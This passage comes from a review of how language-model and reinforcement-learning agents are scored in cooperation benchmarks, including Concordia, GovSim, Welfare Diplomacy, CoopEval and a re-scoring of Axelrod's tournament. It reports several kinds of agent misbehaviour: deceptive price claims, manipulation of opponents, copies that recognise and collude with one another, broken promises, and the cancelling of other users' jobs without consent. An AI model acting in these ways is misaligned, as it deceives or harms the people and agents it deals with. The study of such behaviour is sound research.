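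Tešić and colleagues found that some low-scoring submissions showed more reciprocity and convention following than some high-scoring ones. Some were also more prosocial towards newcomers. The submissions didn't differ clearly on teaching, forgiveness or time pressure.

High-scoring submissions had higher base chances, so Tešić and colleagues suspect that leading teams gained much of their advantage where there was no prosocial demand. The hand-written winner and several learning agents all had high base chances.

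### How far to trust the profiles

The link between high scores and high base chances is partly a result of how the model works. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so $\rho$ supplies most of the factors in most predictions, and a submission that scores well overall, for whatever reason, will tend to have a high $\rho$. Small differences in $\rho$ also produce large differences in expected score. With no demands present, the expected score is $\rho^7$, which is 0.33 for a base chance of 0.85, the highest in the study, and 0.13 for a base chance of 0.74. Differences in particular abilities, such as reciprocity, are therefore stronger evidence about cooperation.

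Even these abilities are hard to identify, because some labels always occur together. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism appear in exactly the same scenarios. Teaching and sanctioning also always appear together. Tešić and colleagues kept one label from each group, but the data can't show whether an agent that does well in the "teaching" scenarios is good at teaching or at sanctioning. Other labels appear in only a handful of scenarios, so there is little evidence for estimating those abilities.

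The model also doesn't account for which substrate a scenario belongs to, which could affect the top team's low reciprocity estimate. In an earlier analysis that did include substrates, Trivedi and colleagues found that the team's best submission was especially weak in the prisoner's dilemma, where its rules favoured defection. If many of the scenarios that call for reciprocity use this game, the low estimate may reflect one poor set of rules rather than a general inability to reciprocate.

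The estimates are less precise than they look. Tešić and colleagues averaged scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 results per scenario for most submissions. These extra results show how reliably an agent performs in the same scenario, but not how it would perform in a different scenario with the same demand. The researchers also tested the model on a random fifth of the blocks rather than on whole scenarios excluded from its training data, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would predict results in new scenarios.

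For several submissions, the demands predicted scores very poorly. Tešić and colleagues compared ability profiles only for submissions where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in the test data. They recommend more informative labels, fewer duplicates and more scenarios for each demand, and suggest adding substrates to the model.

Prunty and colleagues have since moved from yes-or-no labels to graded ones in their work on office tasks. They use a language model to apply written criteria and rate, from 0 to 5, how much each test question demands of each of 18 abilities. Graded labels would suit Melting Pot too, because a yes-or-no label for reciprocity can't distinguish Clean Up bots that wait for two cleaners from those that wait for three.

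## Can an agent's own payoff measure cooperation if the situations are chosen for it?

Agents that scored well in the 2023 contest often did so at the background players' expense. One remedy is to change the score, for example by adding background return. The Concordia Contest, held at NeurIPS a year later, instead kept the agent's own payoff as the score and changed the situations. If an agent can do well only by finding mutual gains (outcomes better for every party than failing to cooperate), its payoff should also measure how well it cooperates.

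In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (December 2025), the organisers call such situations cooperation-eliciting. In their earlier call for entries, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, they promised to rank agents by average return but kept the 2023 contest's definition of cooperative intelligence, which includes promoting social welfare. The later paper replaces social welfare with mutual gains, which brings the definition closer to the score.

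Concordia is a text-based simulator that works like a tabletop role-playing game. Language-model agents play characters with names and life stories, and describe in ordinary language what they want to do. Another language model, the game master, decides what happens. The contest had five substrates:

| Substrate | What the characters do | What makes cooperation difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Each wants a better price |
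| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay | Strikers give up wages |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose which pub to go to | They prefer different pubs, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Defecting can pay in the short term |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each elder also has to satisfy other villagers |

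### Bargaining over apples

Haggling is the simplest case. Suppose a seller paid 2 coins for an apple and a buyer can resell it for 5. At a price of $p$, the seller gains $p-2$ and the buyer gains $5-p$. Any price between 2 and 5 benefits both, but if they don't agree on a price, both get nothing. Individual return therefore rewards an agent for reaching deals.

Individual payoff also rewards an agent for getting the better end of a deal. A seller who always agrees on 3.5 coins earns 1.5 per apple. One who insists on 4.5 and loses a third of the customers earns 2.5 from each of the rest, or an average of about 1.67. The hard bargainer scores higher, although a third of the possible gains are lost. If both merchants are being tested and the score is their average, the price of a completed sale no longer affects the score, and the hard bargainer's approach scores 1, compared with 1.5 for the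 fair one.

Measuring payoffs does have an advantage over judging agents by how cooperative they sound. In one of the contest's logs, an agent playing a merchant named Maeve told a customer that she had paid two coins apiece for her apples and would therefore sell them for one and a half. She then lowered the price to one and a quarter. If she had paid two coins, she was selling at a loss. The organisers used a language model to summarise the agents' behaviour, and its summary credited her with adaptability, patience and "cooperative intent".

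### Does a free rider lose points?

In the main text of the Concordia paper, the organisers describe the contest's score as the proportion of all players in a scenario, focal and background, who play cooperative strategies. In the appendix, they describe it as the agent's individual return, on the grounds that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well.

Labor Collective Action shows why the difference matters. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that five workers each earn 1 coin a day for five days. If at least four of them strike on the first day, the boss doubles everyone's wages from the second day on. Strikers lose the first day's pay. Each worker's total then depends on how many of the others strike:

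| Other workers on strike | Payoff from striking | Payoff from working |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |

In a scenario that elicits cooperation, an agent must cooperate to do well. A worker is in this position when exactly three others are on strike, but does best by free-riding when four are. Whether the strike scenario elicits cooperation from a visitor therefore depends on the background players.

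If a visitor joins four committed strikers, all five cooperate and the first kind of score is 1. If the visitor goes to work instead, that score falls to 0.8, but the visitor's own return rises from 8 to 9. (Collective return rises too, from 40 to 41, because the fifth striker would have given up a day's pay for nothing.)

The contest evidently used individual returns. According to the appendix, average returns across scenarios determined the final ranking, and in each scenario a language model scored agents on what had happened to them. Before analysing these scores, the organisers rescaled them using the lowest and highest values theoretically possible in each scenario, and replaced any score of minus infinity with the lowest value. Neither step would be needed if the scores were proportions of players, which always lie between 0 and 1.

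The contest therefore depended on its scenarios to make free-riding unprofitable. The organisers say only that defecting "typically" lowered an agent's own performance. They also put uncooperative background players into some of the final scenarios to see whether agents would adapt when they had no opportunity to cooperate. In those scenarios, a high return can't be evidence that an agent found mutual gains.

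### Twenty-five agents with the same model

Every agent in the evaluation ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024 that is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Teams wrote only the scaffolding, the code around the model that stores memories, does calculations and prepares its prompts. Because every team used the same model, wealthier teams could not buy an advantage, and differences in score came from the teams' designs.

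The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers tested them on 14 new scenarios with different settings and numbers of players, and with unfamiliar background players. As in Melting Pot, agents played both as residents and as visitors.

The mean normalised score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible payoff and 1 the highest. In the apple example, if 0 stands for no deal and 1 for getting the entire 3-coin gain, two merchants who always trade at the fair price score 0.5 each, and no pair can average more. A mean of 0.426 therefore doesn't show that the agents missed more than half of the available mutual gains. Scores varied greatly between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9.

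A better yardstick is the "rational agent", a ready-made agent that the organisers ran as a baseline. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a results notice from March 2025, reported that 15 submissions had beaten the best baseline. When the organisers later used a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios, only five were clearly better than the rational agent. Most of the others were about as good or significantly worse.

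Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents' expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, which includes enforcing norms by punishing players who don't cooperate. The organisers also estimated each agent's abilities with measurement layouts, the method that Tešić and colleagues applied to the 2023 contest. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the rational agent, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

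The organisers take the lower scores as a sign that the scenarios test cooperation as intended. But with only five substrates, it is hard to distinguish a missing skill from a difficult game. The organisers list persuasion for every substrate except Haggling, and coordination only for Pub Coordination. If agents did badly in Pub Coordination for some other reason, they would appear to be bad at coordinating.

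Some of the failures had little to do with cooperation. Participants often found that an agent said one thing and did another, and the organisers acknowledge that the model sometimes produced no meaningful output. Programming skill also mattered a lot. Among teams that answered a survey afterwards, those that rated their coding skill higher tended to place higher, with a correlation of −0.81 between self-rated skill and final rank (1 is the best rank). The correlation for self-rated knowledge of game theory was 0.20.

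The organisers also acknowledge that the 14 scenarios cover only a small part of the situations in which agents might have to cooperate, and that all of them rely on text. Several participants reported scoring much higher on the public scenarios than in the final evaluation. The organisers think agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, so the low final scores need not reflect a fundamental limit of language models.

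### The leader who lost the final

Because a coin in Haggling and a night at the pub have no common scale, the organisers ranked agents mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess. An agent's rating rises when it beats another agent and falls when it loses. On the usual scale, an agent rated $d$ points above another should beat it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Elo gives each agent a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The organisers therefore also used voting rules, following *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, 2023). Each task counts as a vote that ranks the agents by how well they did on it.

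Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats in a majority of these votes. Ranked pairs accepts majority victories one at a time, starting with the largest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries finds an agent, or a random mixture of agents, that wins against each rival at least as often as it loses. Those agents take the top places, and the method repeats the process with the rest.

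After the main evaluation, the five agents with the highest Elo ratings played a final round against one another and the rational agent. These are their ranks among all 26 agents in the main evaluation, and among the six in the final:

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
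| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 |
| loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15 (tied) | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 |

The organisers' results don't support their statement that the same three agents came out strongest under every method. Megamind is the only agent in the top three in all four rankings of the main evaluation. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, ranged from second to eighth, and came 13th under an experimental method that held a separate election for each run of a scenario.

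In the final, taehun_cgcal came first on Elo and under all three voting rules. Megamind came last on Elo, behind the rational agent, but under the voting rules Megamind came fourth and the rational agent last. In the main evaluation, Megamind had led taehun_cgcal by only 24 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 53% of the time. In the final, taehun_cgcal led Megamind by 128 points, which corresponds to winning 68% of the time.

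In the final, the agents played one another instead of the designers' background players. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while taehun_cgcal looked for common ground between the other agents, taking its own expected profit into account. The second approach may work better among capable strangers, but one final with six agents is too little evidence to tell.

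None of these rankings measures how the other players fared. Participants complained that Elo scores sometimes didn't match their intuitive idea of cooperation. Some also built agents that hardly fit that idea. peace_agent's designers regarded the contest as zero-sum and had their agent manipulate opponents by repeating and altering their statements. Others tried to recognise insiders, as teams had done in 2023. Secret AIgent could detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it had found potential colluders. Neither did very well, finishing 20th and 23rd on Elo.

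### Deciding in advance what counts as cooperation

The organisers restricted themselves to these situations because they wanted to measure cooperation, and an agent should do well in them if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gains. They mention the side benefit of not having to compare the welfare of different people. Collective return depends on such comparisons, and economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether one person's gain can be weighed against another's. Designers who already know which behaviour is cooperative in a scenario don't have to add up anyone's welfare to recognise it. Some comparison remains in resident mode, where several focal agents play characters who may want different things and the score averages their returns.

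Knowing in advance which choice is cooperative also requires deciding whose gains count. In Labor Collective Action, striking is the cooperative choice because higher wages benefit all the workers. But the boss, who is also a character, has to pay those wages. If the boss counts as one of the parties, a successful strike may not be a mutual gain, and the workers' cooperation looks more like collusion.

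The approach also leaves out situations where cooperating leaves an agent worse off. A selfish agent that plans ahead and persuades others well could get top marks in an ideal cooperation-eliciting scenario. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit can therefore earn the same score as one that cares about others. This fits the organisers' definition, which builds on the idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. It fits less well with *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement by the MIT research centre CBMM that invited entrants to build "prosocial agents".

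*Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, by Willis, Du and colleagues, defines the self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep if the group is to be sure of the best total. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the level is 0.6. If each player passes 40% of its reward to the other, defecting on a cooperator earns $0.6\times5=3$ points, the same as mutual cooperation. If players keep more than 60%, defecting on a cooperator earns more.

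At a level of 1, agents can keep everything they earn and self-interest is enough for cooperation. The contest's designers were roughly aiming for this. The Reality Show substrate includes prisoner's dilemmas, but the contestants play a series of games and talk in between, so a good reputation can make cooperation worthwhile. If two strangers played a single round and never met again, an own-payoff score would reward the one who defected.

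## How are language-model agents scored in social dilemmas?

The Concordia Contest ranked agents by their own payoffs. Other benchmarks for language models measure how long a shared resource lasts, how much the whole group earns, who gains from a broken promise, or how well agents serve several users at once. Depending on the benchmark, the model under test plays with copies of itself, other models or scripted players, or plays alone.

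### Keeping a shared resource alive

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on GovSim in 2024. Besides the lake, they used two games with the same arithmetic, in which shepherds share a pasture and factories share a river. Like Perolat and colleagues, they reported several measures. Survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months. Efficiency is the group's total harvest as a percentage of the sustainable maximum, which is 600 tons for the lake. Equality is the score described earlier, expressed as a percentage.

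| Model (tested in 2024) | Survival rate | Harvest per agent | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 66.0 | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 58.5 | 48.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 62.4 | 52.0% | 93.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 20.0 | 16.7% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 20.0 | 16.7% | 57.3% |

GPT-4o did best on every measure. Claude 3 Opus kept the resource from running out more often than GPT-4-turbo but harvested less. The difference in harvest could be due to chance, since both figures are uncertain by about 22 units. Claude 3 Haiku's groups divided the harvest almost as equally as GPT-4o's, but they used up every resource in the first month. Efficiency doesn't fall to zero even then, because five agents who empty a full lake at once still get 20 tons each.

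All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a fifth to test whether the group's habits would last. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit without regard for the others, and it knew nothing of the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, the average harvest from 66.0 to 34.8 and equality from 94.4% to 71.7%. Joining late explains little of the fall in equality. If everyone caught 10 tons a month, a newcomer who missed the first three months would lower equality only from 100% to about 96%. In at least one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but a group of restrained copies was often not robust to a single greedy member.

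### Disarmament among copies

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) made exploitation a regular part of the test. It adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres. The first player to capture 18 centres wins the standard game, but this version has no winner. Each country tries to collect as many points as it can before the game ends, earning one point each year for every centre it holds beyond its number of military units.

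A country with five centres and five units earns nothing, while one with five centres and one unit earns 4 points a year. Disarming therefore raises a country's score, but it also tempts neighbours to seize the undefended centres.

Mukobi and colleagues first had seven copies of the same agent play each other and measured Nash welfare, which is based on each country's average points per year. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, both 2023 models, did better than random play. Most of the agents reached high welfare by disarming together. The researchers then put one or two exploiters into the game and found that most of the agents were highly exploitable.

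The first test couldn't have revealed this, because seven copies that never attack don't need defences. The agent that disarms fastest gets the highest score whether or not it could respond to an invasion. Players can achieve high welfare without becoming vulnerable, though. For a simplified map with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues prove that everyone can safely disarm in the first year of a long enough game if the others would respond to an attack by seizing the attacker's centres. If players instead wait until the last winter to disarm, nobody has time to attack, but they earn points in only one year.

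### Which model should a selfish user choose?

*CoopEval*, from April 2026, takes the point of view of a user who wants the highest payoff. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points and tried every match-up, including each model against itself. They used four social dilemmas, first as single-round games and then with one of four arrangements that make cooperation rational:

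- With repetition, the same players meet again and again, and after each round there is an 80% chance of another.
- With reputation, players change partners each round but can see how a new partner behaved before.
- With mediation, players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public, such as "cooperate if everyone has handed over, otherwise defect".
- With contracts, players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each one does.

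For the last two, the models themselves propose mediators or contracts and vote on them.

The table shows average payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The reputation column is for the version in which players see only their partner's own past rounds.

| Model | Single round | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
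|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.28 | 1.81 | 1.54 | 2.08 | 1.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.06 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 1.17 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.17 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.92 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| Average | 1.10 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.84 |

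In the results table from Tewolde and colleagues, a selfish user would look for the highest figure in a column, while someone designing a marketplace for agents would look at the bottom row, which gives the per-capita return of all players. The best model depends on how the game is set up. GPT-4o came last in the single-round game but first when partners could see each other's past play. The researchers ran each match-up only three times, so some of the margins mean little.

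A good individual score can also come from a weak opponent. In the single-round games, nearly all the models defected throughout, but GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time. GPT-5.2 could therefore expect 1 point against each of five models (including itself) and an average of 2 against GPT-4o. Its average over the six match-ups would be 1.17, which is its score in the table, so everything it earned above the payoff for mutual defection came from exploiting GPT-4o. Claude scored 2.08 under mediation, which is more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, so at least one opponent must have cooperated while Claude's side defected.

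Tewolde and colleagues therefore report a second measure, fitness. They simulate users gradually switching to whichever models earn more, then score each model against the resulting population. GPT-4o loses most of its users in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's payoff falls to 1.00.

With repetition, mediation or contracts in place, selection increases cooperation instead. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), the average over all four games rises from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 with mediation and from 0.80 to 1.00 with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that cooperation under these arrangements can withstand pressure to maximise payoffs. But after selection the population consists mostly of models that do well with one another, so the final scores are closer to a self-play result than to a test with unfamiliar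 partners.

In the reputation tests, the average was only 0.32 when partners changed every round, and it dropped to 0.23 when players could also see the histories of their partner's earlier partners. Models even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history.

### Who gains from a broken promise?

Individual payoff and group welfare can also be combined to classify single decisions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, did this in April 2026 with nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told a model the rules of a game, what it had publicly promised to do and what the other players had promised, and then let it choose its move in private. They called any departure from the promise a lie and sorted the lies by their effects, assuming that everyone else kept their word:

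| Type of lie | Liar's payoff | Group welfare | How often models told one when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Rises or stays the same | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Falls or stays the same | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | 19.3% |

The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases on average. Whether a model can tell a selfish lie depends on the game, so Shi and colleagues divide the number of selfish lies by the number of opportunities to tell one instead of comparing raw counts.

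Group welfare means something different in each of the six games. In the fishing game it is whether the lake survives, in a game about splitting a restaurant bill it is how small the bill is, and in a public goods game it is the total contributed. None of these is collective return. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of group welfare could move some lies into a different category.

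In Shi and colleagues' "weakest link" game, the choice of welfare measure can change how a lie is classified. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, then gains 3 points for each unit of the lowest effort in the group and loses 2 points for each unit of its own. Suppose one player promises an effort of 5 and the other two promise 1. If all keep their word, the first player ends up with −7 points and the others with 1 each. If the first player instead makes no effort, it gets 0 and the others get −2 each. Shi and colleagues measure welfare by the lowest effort, which falls from 1 to 0, so the lie counts as selfish. If they used collective return, the lie would count as win-win, because the group's total rises from −5 to −4.

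The altruistic category also includes lies that require no sacrifice from the liar. Most of the altruistic lies came from the fishing game, where everyone gets nothing if the group takes too much. A lie that prevents this counts as altruistic only if the liar's own payoff doesn't rise, so the liar must catch nothing. It would also have got nothing by keeping its promise, because the group would have taken too much.

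The overall rate of lying also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers assigned the promises. An agent that always made the same move, whatever it had promised, would break half of its promises in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six. That averages 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. A high rate can therefore mean that an assigned promise has no influence on the model's move. The paper also found that, in most models, the written reasoning behind most of the lies showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, which is consistent with this interpretation.

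In this test, the model is given a list of what the other players have promised to do, rather than playing with copies of itself or unfamiliar agents, so no one reacts to its choices. The results show how the model responds to a chance to break its word, but not how it fares among players who also break theirs.

### An agent each, or one agent for everybody

The payoffs in these games are points. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used more practical tasks and newer models in October 2026. In their tests, several users need the same limited resource. Researchers share a budget of computing tokens, programmers share a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients share a clinic's calendar, and friends share a food order or a booking. Either each user has an agent and the agents can send one another messages, or a single coordinator serves everyone. These are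 the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

| Setting | What counts as success | One agent per user | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Code queue | Value of the code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

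In the fourth setting, success means the final order or booking respects one particular user's request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator achieved this about twice as often as the teams.

Agents that each serve their own user can leave the group worse off, even when they are copies of one model and can talk to each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily safe.

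The experiment doesn't establish that agents fail because they are loyal to their own users, since a coordinator differs from a team both in serving everybody and in having all the requests at once. Many of the failures look more like poor communication or hesitation than like agents pushing for their own users' interests.

In the clinic, agents often didn't push hard enough for their own patients. When Claude Sonnet 5's agents failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, they often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator, which still had the original instructions.

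With food orders and bookings, the problem was often timing. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule.

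In the token budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Adding a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first raised teams with four or eight users above the coordinator. Each user still had a separate agent under all of these remedies, so divided loyalty can't explain the whole gap. A cleaner test would give separate agents a common goal and compare them with agents that each serve one user.

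A group score can also reward conduct that users would object to. In the token budget, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Collective return includes the value of the job that went ahead but not the objection of the user whose job was cancelled.

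### What a test among copies leaves out

Copies of an agent can earn a high collective return together even if the agent can't resist exploitation. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, unconditional cooperators and grim players get identical self-play scores because their partners never defect. But against a constant defector, the unconditional cooperator earns nothing, while the grim player is exploited only in the first round and earns 9 points.

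Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested this problem in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026). Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a probability that the researchers vary from zero to one. An equal share of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

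The researchers first had each model play with five copies of itself, then with five scripted players who never contribute. One player can't reach 120 alone, so everything the model gives in the second test is wasted. This isn't apparent at the start, but the model can calculate it as the game goes on. If it gives 2 each round, the pool holds 12 after six rounds, and even if all six players gave the maximum in the last four rounds, the total would reach only 108.

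| Model | Target reached among copies | Payoff among copies | Given beside five non-contributors | Of which after the target was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 29.9 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 30.7 | 11.1 |

Gemini and Grok tie for the highest success rate when each plays in groups of its own copies. But Grok's groups kept contributing long after they had reached the target, and ended up with a quarter as much as Gemini's groups. Grok and Qwen also kept contributing after the pool could no longer reach the target. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this, since the players had to add up the pool themselves.

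Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of loss, which helps nobody. Their cooperation with copies of themselves looks more like a habit of contributing an equal share than a response to risk. However, the instructions in these games never stated a goal. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk, Qwen gave much less than before, and Grok still gave nearly everything.

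Mixed groups failed in ways that did not appear in self-play. All-Gemini groups never missed the target, but five Gemini players with one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which leaves the group at 118, 2 units short of the target, if everyone else gives exactly their share. Grok gave more than its share, which was wasteful in all-Grok groups but helped mixed ones. One Grok player was enough for five Qwen players to reach the target in most games.

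Ranking the players in a mixed group by individual payoff wouldn't solve the problem, because they share the same pool and the same risk, so whoever gives less expects to keep more whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied higher earners. The copying favoured Qwen, and at a 90% risk of loss, 47% of groups were expected to reach the target, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

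Cooperation isn't always easier when a model plays copies of itself. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that identical reasoning helps two copies when they need to choose the same action but hurts when they need to choose different ones, because nothing determines which copy should take which action. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that on tasks where players must match without communicating, models from one family did better together because their answers varied less. They point out that real deployments often mix models.

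Knowing that a partner is similar may itself change an agent's behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes experiments in which two agents are told what percentage of their decisions match, and finds that this information can induce cooperation. An agent that cooperates for this reason may stop when it meets a different model.

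## How far do rankings move when the reward or the scoring rule changes?

A new measure can reorder agents in two ways. Researchers can re-score finished play, which changes only what counts, or retrain the agents under a different reward, which also changes their moves. Melting Pot re-scored its agents by background return, and the prosocial agents, which had trailed on focal return, came out ahead. Long-running contests offer more examples of re-scoring.

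### Axelrod's tournament, scored again

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited scientists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier examples (5, 3, 1 and 0). Fourteen programs and one that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, won both this tournament and a second one with 63 programs. Many researchers concluded that it was a good general strategy for such conflicts.

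Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, questioned that conclusion. They ranked the first tournament again by the number of matches each program had won, and tit-for-tat came last with none. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it can draw a match but never win one. Across the 15 programs, the rank correlation between points and wins was −0.10. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.)

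Joss won the most matches, beating 12 of its 14 opponents, but came 12th on points. (The paper's text credits the 12 wins to another program, but its table of match scores shows they were Joss's.) Joss beat tit-for-tat by 230 points to 225, in a match where two cooperators would have scored 600 each. Two programs that cooperate for all 200 rounds draw, so counting wins gives no credit for cooperation. The re-scoring shows that tit-for-tat's success depends on the criterion, but counting wins is a poor criterion for a mixed-motive game.

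Collective return is a more relevant alternative, and Rapoport and colleagues reprint the match scores needed to calculate it. Adding both players' points in each match puts tit-for-tat first again, with an average of 1,011 out of a possible 1,200. The top six programs are the same as in the ranking by individual points, and the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.89. The random program moves furthest, from last to ninth. It averaged only 276 points, but its partners averaged 524 against it, more than against any other program.

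The tournament format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, put the group winners in a final, and worked through all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the tournaments. The program originally ranked second won 30%, and the one originally ranked sixth won 25%.

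Tit-for-tat owed its original victory largely to two weaker programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. It earned 597 points against each of them, while most of the other programs that never defected first earned between 158 and 433. In a final without the kingmakers, tit-for-tat lost this advantage.

The format changed which program came first, but the order among the top eight hardly matters because the finals were extremely close. When only these eight play, their totals all lie between 4,789 and 4,794 points. All eight avoided defecting first, so they cooperated almost throughout when they met one another.

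Rapoport and colleagues also point to simulations in which different payoffs produced different winners. They conclude that Axelrod's question of how to play the game effectively is still open, partly because he never said whether "effectively" meant a high individual payoff, a high joint payoff or something else.

### A team that played for one member

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, organisers held new tournaments in 2004 and 2005. Under the new rules, moves sometimes went wrong at random, and researchers could enter several programs. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe how their University of Southampton team won the noisy tournament in both years.

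Their programs opened each match with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. Ordinary team members cooperated with one another and defected against strangers. When one recognised the team's leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member nothing. The leader played tit-for-tat against strangers. In 2004 the researchers entered four teams of 28 programs each, and the winning leader scored 13% more than the runner-up among the competing programs.

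Marlshmallows used a similar password in the Melting Pot contest almost twenty years later, but for a different purpose. That contest scored the average of the focal agents, so a team gained nothing by moving reward between its members, whereas the 2004 tournament ranked programs individually, so a team could benefit from sacrificing 27 of them to raise the score of one.

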